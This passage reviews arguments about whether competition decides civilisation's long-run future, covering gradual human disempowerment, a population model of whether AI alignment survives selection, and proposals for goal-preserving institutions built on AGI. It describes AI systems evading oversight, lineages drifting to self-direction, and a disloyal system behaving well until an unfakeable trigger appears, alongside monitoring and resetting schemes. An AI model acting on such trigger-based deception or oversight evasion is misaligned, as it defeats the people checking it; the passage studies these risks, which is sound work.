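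He describes the role of competition only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and that seems right. Ancient DNA shows that Europe's first farmers descended mostly from migrants from what is now Turkey rather than from local hunter-gatherers, but in the Middle East several genetically distinct groups took up farming where they already lived. The pressure could also take a long time to act. Farmers had settled within a few hundred kilometres of Denmark by about 5000 BC, but the people there went on living mainly by fishing and hunting for roughly another thousand years, so an effort to preserve that way of life could have succeeded for forty generations before it failed.

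In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a general account of when competition overrides choice. Some scholars hold that societies choose their technologies, and others that technology drives society. Dafoe argued that both can be right, depending largely on the scale. Someone studying one town's tram system will find plenty of politics and accident. But over centuries and across many rival states, military and economic competition limits which arrangements survive. He called this account "military–economic adaptationism".

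For more than two centuries, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns licensed gunmakers, restricted foreign trade and faced little threat from abroad, and the country's weapons fell far behind Europe's. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders faced fleets they could not defeat, and within a few decades the country had a modern army and navy. Milner and Solstad argue more generally in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition among states is stronger.

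Many modern practices seem to survive despite being a disadvantage. Assadi's example is civilian nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels though it is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such practices may not last. People today live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, but if growth in wealth ever reaches a physical limit, population growth could use up the surplus. Technology also changes too quickly for institutions to become fully adapted to any one level of it. If invention slowed or stopped, as it would at technological maturity, selection would have time to favor the best-adapted institutions.

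The farming case is therefore good evidence that competition can lead people to an outcome they didn't choose, but weaker evidence that nobody can stop it. Stone Age bands, unlike modern states, had no writing and no way to reach an agreement across a continent.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Modern states might still fail to stop it if the competitive pressure acted on the states themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could have this effect without a sudden jump in ability or any system plotting to seize power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because all three need human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Consumer spending makes up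 about 70 per cent, and consumers usually have money to spend because an employer needs their work.

If machines could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, that connection would weaken. A company that had managers check every decision would lose business to one that let its machines decide. People and firms would expect this and invest less in human skills, which would make replacement more attractive. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens' consent less. The government could try to protect its citizens, but the companies would have the money to influence legislation and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to lose their positions to people who don't.

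People might do well for a while. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, they could grow richer through investments or a basic income while their share of economic decisions fell towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs.

In this account, the competing variants are firms, governments and ways of running them. They don't need to reproduce biologically, because successful practices attract investment and imitation while unsuccessful firms close. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome, because an obedient system could still help a company remove its last human managers. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

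The case that competitive pressure exists is more convincing than the case that it is strong. Governments already forbid many profitable practices, such as child labour, and law-abiding firms survive because their domestic rivals face the same law. Competition from abroad makes such laws harder to keep, but not impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But AI might stop improving before the process was complete if unemployment led voters to close data centres, or if unrest disrupted the supply of chips.

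Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, they explain more about who would lose power than about how civilisation would end up. The machines then making the decisions might keep competing, or they might agree to stop.

### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three conditions: a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

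A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but have bad long-run effects. Assadi gives one reason to expect such a government: the largest unit of organisation has tended to grow, from single cells to animals and from small bands to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small fraction of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

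Such a government might form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi points out that industrialisation took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. This seems too high, because Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose about seventeenfold, and the same multiple would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. That share might still be enough for conquest, particularly if the country could also block nuclear missiles.

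With strong multilateral coordination, separate powers could agree to hold back together. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places, and they enforced these rules themselves. States did something comparable when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Whether rivals could do this with a decisive technology depends on how well they can verify and enforce a bargain.

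If defenders had a strong advantage, no agreement would be necessary, because a community could ignore its competitors without losing its territory to them. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were once in this position, because the stronger farming societies could not reach them by sea.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula. Let *W* stand for a world government, *C* for strong multilateral coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage. Then

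P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *W*) × P(no *C*, given no *W*) × P(no *D*, given neither *W* nor *C*).

He gives no estimates of his own, because he wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. The figures below are illustrations.

| Chance of no world government | Chance of no strong coordination, given that | Chance of no defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
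| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.9% |

For the bound to fall below 1 per cent, the three factors have to average about 0.21. That means being about 79 per cent confident of a world government, equally confident of coordination if there is no world government, and equally confident of a defensive advantage if there is neither. Great confidence in one condition would also be enough, such as 99 per cent confidence in a world government.

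Treating the conditions as independent makes it easy to underestimate the second and third factors. The distrust that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder too. Someone who gives coordination an even chance overall might put its chance of failing at 0.8 if no world government forms. With 0.5 for the other two factors, the bound rises from 12.5 to 20 per cent.

In a note, Assadi multiplies the result by one minus the probability that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power, before an evolutionary future can take place. A 20 per cent chance of such an event would reduce the bound from 34 per cent to about 27 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable for the question of whether humanity will choose its future. It is too large for the wider question of whether competition will determine the end state, because several AI systems that had taken power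 from humans might then compete with one another.

The formula gives a true lower bound only for someone who accepts, as Assadi says, that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions. That is a strong assumption, because his definition requires an evolutionary future to be one that almost nobody would have chosen, and unrestrained competition might sometimes lead to a world that many people would have happily chosen. Someone who thought this would happen half the time should halve the 34 per cent to 17. Assadi also accepts that choosing a future well would take a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, as well as avoiding competition.

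He is also cautious about acting on the argument. The more strongly someone believes that competition drives history, the less reason they have to think their own efforts could change its course. Trying to create a world government could also raise the risk of a worldwide tyranny with no outside rivals to learn from or fear.

### Does selection always lead to the same place?

Even if none of these conditions ever holds, competition would decide the end state in advance only if it led to the same result from different starting points, as it sometimes does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of flight, which evolved in animals more than once although very few possible genomes code for a working wing. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, including China, Mexico and New Guinea.

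The microbiologist Richard Lenski has tested this under unusually controlled conditions. In 1988 he started twelve almost identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical flasks and fed them a little glucose. Every day his team transfers one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back over six or seven generations. The researchers regularly freeze samples so they can revive a population's ancestors and compare them with their descendants.

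All twelve populations evolved larger cells and came to grow considerably faster than their ancestor under these conditions. But after about 31,000 generations, one population alone evolved the ability to use citrate as food, and its numbers rose severalfold. The broth had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present.

Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount tested whether this was a rare event that could have happened at any time. He revived frozen samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared in some of the replays, but only those started from later generations. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the change much more likely, and nobody watching at the time would have known that it mattered.

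Other researchers have questioned how exceptional the event was. A team led by Scott Minnich reported in 2016 that it had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* many times, in some cases within a hundred generations, by growing them in conditions that favored the ability more directly. So part of the obstacle in Lenski's experiment may have been its daily routine. Given much more time, the other eleven populations might also evolve the ability.

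The experiment suggests that selection among post-humans might determine some features of the end state, while others depend on history. Selection seems likely to produce efficient use of energy, for example. Similarly, farming societies all had to grow food, but they spoke unrelated languages, worshipped different gods and lived under very different governments. If many of the features people care about depend on history, early events could considerably influence the outcome even under competition.

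The fact that early events can affect the outcome doesn't by itself mean that anyone can shape it. In 1988 nobody could have predicted which flask would evolve citrate use, or which earlier mutation would help make it possible, but the experimenters could have prevented it by leaving citrate out of the broth. People facing a post-human transition may likewise be better able to influence the conditions under which successors compete than to pick the winner. Bostrom's tax on outsourcing is one way to influence those conditions.

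### Competing now and spending later

The most serious reply to the argument is that post-humans, unlike bacteria, could presumably plan. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it the following year. Suppose one civilisation wants only to spread and another wants to fill the places it reaches with happy lives. If the second stops to build a pleasant society at every star, it will lose the race. But it can foresee that, so it can expand as fast as its rival until there is nowhere left to go, and only then turn to what it values.

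Shulman argued that the extra goal would barely slow a probe down. A probe able to build a colony would already carry heavy equipment and enormous amounts of information, and instructions about what to do after settlement would add almost nothing. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time its rival had travelled ten billion light-years. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. The expansion of the universe would also end the race eventually, so a tiny handicap wouldn't have unlimited time to build up. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could hold on to much of the final territory, but observed that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

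Christiano explained why history offers so few examples. Animals mostly act on immediate drives, so those that happened to have drives towards survival and reproduction left more offspring. People can plan, but their children inherit their values very imperfectly, and an organisation must recruit its staff from the same population as everyone else. Machines that could pass on their goals exactly would not face these limits. Christiano expected selection among them to favour patience. If two equally wealthy investors each earn 5 per cent a year, and one spends 4 per cent of her wealth every year while the other spends 1 per cent, the patient investor will have about nineteen times as much after a century, whatever she intends to do with it.

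If this is right, competition selects for how agents behave while they compete but has little effect on their final goals. Bostrom's scenarios would then apply mainly to beings who could not postpone their pleasures, or could not trust their later selves and descendants to remember the reason for postponing them.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts part of this. He thinks far-sighted altruists could keep enough power to survive, but expects them to remain a minority. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that people have never had to justify as a strategy, and competition might eliminate them. Many corporations, governments and rich individuals plan carefully without being altruistic.

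Tomasik also doubts that very long time horizons are much of an advantage. A saver will usually do better than a spender, but it is unclear how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone defeat a company that plans shrewdly for the next ten. Selfish people might plan just as far ahead if they expected to live for billions of years. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change in either direction because it is often easy to construct one for each direction. He starts by guessing that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will be roughly the same as it is among powerful people today. He still expects the specific values of future agents to be very different from present ones, because values change for social reasons even when selection is weak.

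Tomasik mostly doubts that patient altruists would win a large share. Another problem is that patient agents of any kind might not keep their values for long enough. During the race they would need to redesign themselves and create successors, and Bostrom's warning about enhancement and learning applies at every step. An agent that cares exactly what its successors want has to check each new design before trusting it, while a rival that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and experiment more freely. But careless rivals would often create successors that turned on them, and this is a real disadvantage, since colonies have often broken away from their parent countries.

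The dispute therefore depends heavily on how large a disadvantage an agent incurs by keeping a goal that doesn't itself help it compete. Lo and Zhao have modelled a closely related disadvantage, that of machines serving humans. If keeping the goal slows growth by 1 per cent per generation, a rival that starts as one millionth of the population needs only about 1,390 generations to reach half of it. If keeping the goal slows growth by one part in a trillion, the rival needs about 14 trillion generations.

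## A population model of whether alignment with humans lasts

The goal of serving people doesn't itself help a machine multiply, so competition might eliminate that goal however well designers built the first machines.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued informally that this is likely. By "selfish" he meant any behaviour that spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells them only not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so he expected them to do better and other companies to copy them. He also doubted that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals often help their relatives, but machines would be far more similar to one another than to us. Animals and people also return favours,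 but he thought machines would do so only while humans had something useful to offer.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this exchange of favours mathematically. They begin with Butler's suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. They find that selection can favour machines that help people, but that dependence alone isn't enough.

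### Helping people as a form of insurance

The individuals in the model are "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of an AI system. A lineage is a set of instances that inherit the same way of behaving, such as a family of models from one company. A generation is one round of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

An aligned instance does something useful for people, such as public-health work, with resources it could have used to make new instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make more of itself. Alignment here refers only to what a system does, whatever its motives. Each lineage has an aligned share, the proportion of its instances that help people, and passes this share on to the next generation.

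Instances of one lineage run on the same trained model and often on the same infrastructure, so a hidden flaw or a power shortage could disable all of them at once. People would then have to restore them, and might choose to restore the ones that had been useful. Alignment would therefore put a lineage at a small disadvantage every year but help it recover after a disaster.

Some invented figures illustrate how this could favour a mixture of the two behaviours. Let *f* be the aligned share of a lineage. In 90 per cent of periods there is no failure, and the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.4*f*. In the other 10 per cent there is a failure, people restore only aligned instances, and the lineage multiplies by 1.2*f*.

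| Aligned share | Growth without a failure | Growth with a failure | Simple average | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 0.12 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.55 |

The fully self-directed lineage has the highest simple average, but the first failure wipes it out. Because growth compounds, the lineage that eventually outnumbers the rest is the one with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which here is

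0.9 ln(2 − 0.4*f*) + 0.1 ln(1.2*f*).

The slope of this expression is 0.1/*f* − 0.36/(2 − 0.4*f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.5. After 100 periods that include exactly ten failures, a half-aligned lineage would be about 39 times as large as a fully aligned one that started at the same size. In this example, lineages that help people about half the time end up more numerous without anyone needing to give the machines a concern for human welfare.

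### Accuracy and autonomy

People in this example never help a self-directed instance by mistake. Suppose instead that they restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The best aligned share then falls from 0.5 to about 0.39 if *s* is 0.9, and to zero if *s* is below about 0.74.

When people help all instances equally, alignment puts a lineage at a disadvantage. This is true even if aligned machines make humanity richer and better at repairing computers, because rival lineages benefit from the repairs too.

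Lo and Zhao derive the best share for any case in which people offer help only after failures and direct it better than chance. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in each generation, and *c* the fraction of its normal growth that an aligned instance gives up. Let *h* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by the amount of help people can give. Then

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

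except that the best share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and one if it gives more than one.

Even if people make no mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself, the aligned share cannot exceed *p*/*c*. If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations (*p*) and alignment reduces growth by 10 per cent (*c*), at most a fifth of the lineage's activity will be aligned. People would need to be more than about 86 per cent accurate to sustain any alignment. Once the lineage could restore itself about a fifth as well as people could, even perfect accuracy would not be enough.

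The earlier illustration also shows the effect of autonomy. If self-directed instances can restore themselves at a rate *a*, the lineage multiplies by 1.2*f* + *a*(1 − *f*) after a failure. The best aligned share is 0.32 when *a* is 0.2, and it falls to zero once *a* exceeds about 0.43. Lo and Zhao's own model lets aligned instances restore themselves as well, which would raise this threshold to about 0.67 with these figures. Both thresholds are far below 1.2, the rate at which people restore aligned instances, so reciprocity could break down well before people have little left to offer, which is the point Hendrycks had in mind.

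The insurance also depends on instances acting independently, so that some are aligned while others are not. If all instances took the same action in each generation, selection would favour either full alignment or full self-direction. With the illustrative figures, it would favour full self-direction once *a* exceeded about 0.16, so coordination among instances would make alignment harder to keep.

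### Paying for good behaviour in ordinary times

People can also reward aligned instances when nothing has gone wrong. If they reliably reward only these instances, and by enough to make up for what they lose by being aligned, then aligned instances do at least as well as the others in every period. Selection then favours full alignment, however rare failures are.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes today's language models similarly. He traces living things' drives to survive and compete to their need to keep finding food and repairing themselves. A language model has no such need, because data-centre staff keep it running and it produces answers for somebody else. Developers and users keep the models they find useful, so he expects these systems to flatter people rather than try to dominate them.

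Heylighen thinks the danger would come from agents that could grow and copy themselves without being useful to anyone. They might, for example, compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate.

Heylighen's distinction between useful tools and independent replicators corresponds roughly to low and high values of *h* in Lo and Zhao's formula. But Lo and Zhao treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and in their model alignment can disappear while machines still rely on people for most of their repairs. A system can also be useful to a customer without benefiting humanity. For example, a fraudster will pay for a system that writes convincing scam letters, and those payments would reward a lineage that harms people. Heylighen recognises that people may use AI to harm others, and he proposes training systems to refuse such requests.

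### Why the help might stop

A lineage could become less dependent on people by investing in its own repairs. In the illustration, each 0.4 of normal growth that an instance gives up for alignment brings 1.2 of growth after a failure, or three units for each unit given up. If self-repair brought more than three, selection would favour lineages that switched to it completely. Lo and Zhao show that a small improvement in repair technology could abruptly take the aligned share from its highest level to zero, if it made self-repair yield more than alignment.

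Dependence could also weaken without any new technology. Suppose a fixed number of engineers can restore a fixed number of instances after each failure. As the AI population grows, each instance is less likely to be restored, so alignment becomes less worthwhile. If the lineages can grow without human help, the chance of restoration keeps falling until alignment disappears for good. If they can't, later failures shrink the population again, and alignment may return.

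People might also stop directing their help carefully. Checking what AI systems actually do takes time and money, but people who do no checking can still benefit from well-behaved systems, so targeting is a public good. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately, and assume that children inherit their parents' habit. If everyone benefits equally from alignment, those who target their help gradually disappear because only they spend time and money on checking, and alignment disappears with them.

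If careful people also receive some private benefit, the outcome can depend on how many of them there are at the start. If there are enough, alignment becomes worthwhile for the machines, which makes checking more worthwhile for people, so checking spreads. With fewer, checking may die out, even though everyone would be better off if it had spread.

This part of the model seems too pessimistic about human institutions. People can change their habits without waiting for natural selection, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. The fishermen of Alanya monitored one another without any government. But countries still face a free-rider problem, since each would like the others to pay for evaluating AI systems they all use.

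### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection might preserve some alignment but not enough. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow on its own, that aligned AI activity speeds up this growth, and that self-directed AI activity slows it down. Both effects grow stronger as the amount of AI per person increases.

If the influence of AI can increase without limit, humans survive only if the aligned share of AI activity exceeds h/(h + b), where h is the harm done by a unit of self-directed activity and b is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity. When harm and benefit are equally strong, more than half of AI activity must be aligned. In the earlier case, with failures in 2 per cent of generations and a 10 per cent cost, at most a fifth can be aligned. If the AI population could also outgrow the human population without human help, the model predicts that humans would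 eventually die out, even though AI would still do some useful things for them.

In the model, by contrast, machines that depend completely on humans for repair cannot drive humanity to extinction, even when they are mostly self-directed. A shrinking human population repairs fewer failed machines, so their numbers fall, they do less harm, and people may recover.

Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI could grow independently, but people could still encourage alignment by offering help. Humans reached the safe side within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs. In one run that Lo and Zhao describe in detail, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and people became numerous enough to make alignment worthwhile. In another, there was only one failure, AI grew faster,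 and the human population declined towards zero.

In the model, early events can permanently change the outcome, and people could foresee the direction of the change. Slowing AI's early growth or increasing people's capacity to help would improve humanity's chances.

### After control ends

For now, people can influence systems more directly than through rewards and repairs, because they choose which ones to deploy, fund and copy. They can refuse to copy systems that behave badly. If evaluators make mistakes, very harsh penalties can favour systems that evade oversight. But moderate penalties can make genuine alignment the most successful behaviour for as long as control lasts.

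Lo and Zhao then consider what happens when people no longer control replication. Suppose people also offer aligned and self-directed instances the same help, and give no other rewards. If alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent and failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls by about 5 per cent in each AI generation. If a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio falls in that time to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, of its starting value.

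The speed of this erosion depends heavily on how many AI generations pass in each human generation. Lo and Zhao consider between 25 and 120, based on training cycles of about a year down to three months. The table applies the same 5 per cent cost to a population that starts with 99 fully aligned instances for every self-directed one.

| AI generations per human generation | Aligned-to-self-directed ratio after one human generation, relative to the start | Aligned share after one human generation | Aligned share after two |
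|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 96% | 88% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 88% | 37% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 17% | less than 0.1% |

Alignment erodes much more slowly if people keep helping mainly the aligned instances. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share was still at least 87 per cent during the first human generation after control ended. It was falling towards long-run levels of 48, 38 and 20 per cent, and typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to come close to them. The population heading for 20 per cent would look safe for a long time but end up below the one-third aligned share that Lo and Zhao assumed people needed to survive.

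Control determines the mixture of lineages when it ends, but it doesn't change which of them selection will then favour. However, if no fully self-directed lineage exists when control ends, alignment can fall only to the level of the least aligned existing lineage, unless a new variant appears. This is similar to Bostrom's choice between preventing competitive variants and changing which variants do best. Prevention would have to work in every later generation, whereas rewards could keep favouring alignment even after a bad variant appeared.

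People might also lose control without deciding to give it up. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to humans who keep the ability to manage without AI. That ability is a burden in normal times and useful only when AI systems fail. As the systems become more reliable, fewer people will maintain it, and humanity will be less able to refuse to copy a system it distrusts.

### How far to trust the model

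The paper is a working draft dated November 2026. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to extend the model, derive several mathematical results and prepare drafts, which they reviewed and edited. Independent checks of the proofs would be valuable for this reason, although the basic result about insurance is easy to verify by hand.

The assumptions about the world are a larger problem. The model is reduced-form, meaning it assumes how AI affects the size of the human population instead of deriving this from production, wages or politics. It also measures human success by population size, so it would count it as coexistence if billions of people survived comfortably while machines made every important decision.

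In practice, the owner of a failed lineage would probably restore it, rather than "humans" in general. A company has reason to restore a profitable system whether or not it benefits anyone else, which makes human help less accurate in the model's terms. The best share also depends heavily on how often failures occur, and Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that destroy every instance that nobody restores. It is also unclear what counts as a generation, and they acknowledge that the limit *p*/*c* depends on the definition.

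They therefore present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. To see how demanding the conditions are, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems could not restore themselves. The aligned share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of these combinations. Nobody knows whether the ranges are realistic, so this figure is not a probability of survival. Making any one range more favourable raised it to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent. Adding a reward in ordinary times, worth a fifth of an instance's normal growth, raised it to 36.4 per cent.

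## The argument that a design can be made to last

Selection could undo a founder's work, but so could wars, rebellions, earthquakes and changes of mind, and over a million years even rare events become likely. Anyone who hopes to shape the end state has to explain why their influence would survive them.

### How quickly an effect fades

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), offers a simple way to measure the problem. If a donor builds a town's first library, the gift stops making a difference when the library burns down, or when the town would have built one anyway, say ten years later. Tarsney calls such occurrences "exogenous nullifying events". After the first of them, the state of the world no longer depends on what the donor did.

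Let *r* be the yearly chance of such an event. If *r* never changes, the chance that an effect survives for *t* years is about e^(−*rt*), and the effect lasts 1/*r* years on average.

| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Average duration | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99% | 37% |

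Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public-health programme that gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and its benefits come after that. If civilisation stays on Earth, reducing *r* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million multiplies the value of the second option by about 1,000. If settlers spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, the same reduction multiplies it by about 140 billion, because an effect that lasts longer also reaches far more stars.

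With his deliberately pessimistic figures, the second option does more good than the health programme only if *r* is below about 1.35 in 10,000 with space settlement, or 1.2 in 100 million without it. The second threshold looks nearly impossible to meet, but it depends heavily on his other guesses, including that $1 million improves the chance of survival by two in 100 trillion. If it improved the chance by one in ten billion instead, and the Solar System later held a hundred times as much value as it does now, *r* would only need to be below 0.6 per cent.

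Nobody knows what *r* is. In a passage that *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and disputes, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that technologically advanced generations may face an existential risk of 1 per cent per century or more. At exactly 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a million years is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates a related quantity, the yearly chance that the world changes too much for historical trends to help anyone judge a policy. Answers in a forecasting tournament implied a chance between 0.05 and 0.7 per cent. The paper adopts 2 per cent, partly because the tournament's figures covered only two kinds of upheaval, catastrophe and very rapid economic growth. At 2 per cent, today's trends would remain a useful guide for 50 years on average. A policy's effects could last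 longer, but nobody could say in advance whether they would still be good.

Uncertainty about *r* makes long-lasting effects more likely than a single middle estimate would suggest. Suppose the two rates in the table are equally likely. The expected duration is then half of 1,000 years plus half of a million, or about 500,000 years, whereas the average rate of about 1 in 2,000 would give only 2,000 years. Almost all of the expected duration comes from the possibility that *r* is tiny. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the case for trying to improve the far future much stronger, but that the case may then depend on very small probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people distrust decisions made on that basis.

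Lack of power or ignorance might prevent a person from influencing the far future. Tarsney thinks ignorance is the more serious obstacle. Someone who knew the likely consequences of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions in it to make them obey. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that ignorance defeats every attempt to influence events a billion or more years away. He thinks nobody is justified in believing that even a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad effects than good ones that far ahead. He also argues that if an action has any chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, these swamp its finite effects in any calculation of expected value. That argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to an action's finite effects tomorrow.

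Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring the far future. He accepts that the risk might fall, but notes that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today. The main reply to washing out is that future institutions could push *r* close to zero. Doing so would also help with ignorance, because an effect is easier to foresee when somebody keeps correcting departures from it.

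### What an institution would need

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that people could build institutions that pursue a goal for millions of years once they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such an institution might protect democracy, ban certain weapons or maintain reverence for a particular religion. It would have to preserve its goal, keep acting on it, and survive anything that might stop it.

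Written records preserve goals badly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing, and they didn't record enough of their views to show what they would have thought of it. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be an emulation of a founder, or an AI system that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the founders.

Digital copies also need not decay. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a chance *e* of 1 in 1,000 of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. A machine compares the copies once a year and restores any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted in the same year. The chance of this is 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 3 in a million.

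| Copies | Yearly chance that the majority is wrong | Average time until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million years |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 29 billion years |

Each extra pair of copies makes the record last about 300 times as long. Machines can protect calculations in a similar way, by performing each step several times and passing on the most common answer. The duplication they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long calculations remain practical.

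These figures don't hold if one accident can corrupt every copy at once. For example, a meteorite could destroy all seven copies if they were in the same data centre. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread copies across the Earth and eventually beyond it, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

An institution also needs staff who keep trying to do what its founders wanted. Human staff want other things as well, such as status. AGI would let an institution automate every task on which its survival depended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue an intended goal, but they think the problem would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world. Human-level systems would be good enough. The institution could also check them by slow and expensive methods, because it could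 ban faster competitors, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model rival lineages wear alignment away. And it could tolerate some mistakes. A system for preventing biological attacks wouldn't have to settle every borderline case as its designers would, as long as it stopped obvious attacks.

Even a system that began with the right goal might change as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to an earlier version that had passed its tests, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a problem, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design.

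Testers could also put a system through simulated crises, but a disloyal system might behave well until it saw a signal that no tester could fake, such as the published factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems more closely whenever something so unusual happens, and examining their internal computations for hidden aims. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AGI that it understood well enough.

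Natural disasters are the easiest threat to deal with. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one permanently destroys civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000, or about one in a million per year, which is the lower of the two values of *r* in the first table. Machines could reduce this risk further, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, which machines with nuclear power or stored fuel wouldn't need.

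Rebels would be harder to deal with. Finnveden and colleagues consider having one AI system watch each person. In 2022, hardware they thought roughly matched or exceeded a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They think much less surveillance might be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

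### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions would be feasible, but not that anyone will build them, since perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution they could never change. They also don't claim that today's choices matter greatly for the outcome, because most people might come to agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. And they don't think that stability would always require great effort. Values might stabilize by default if invention had ended, people no longer aged, and AI systems were equally effective whatever their goals.

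They describe the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid, and the argument about acting on goals as less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

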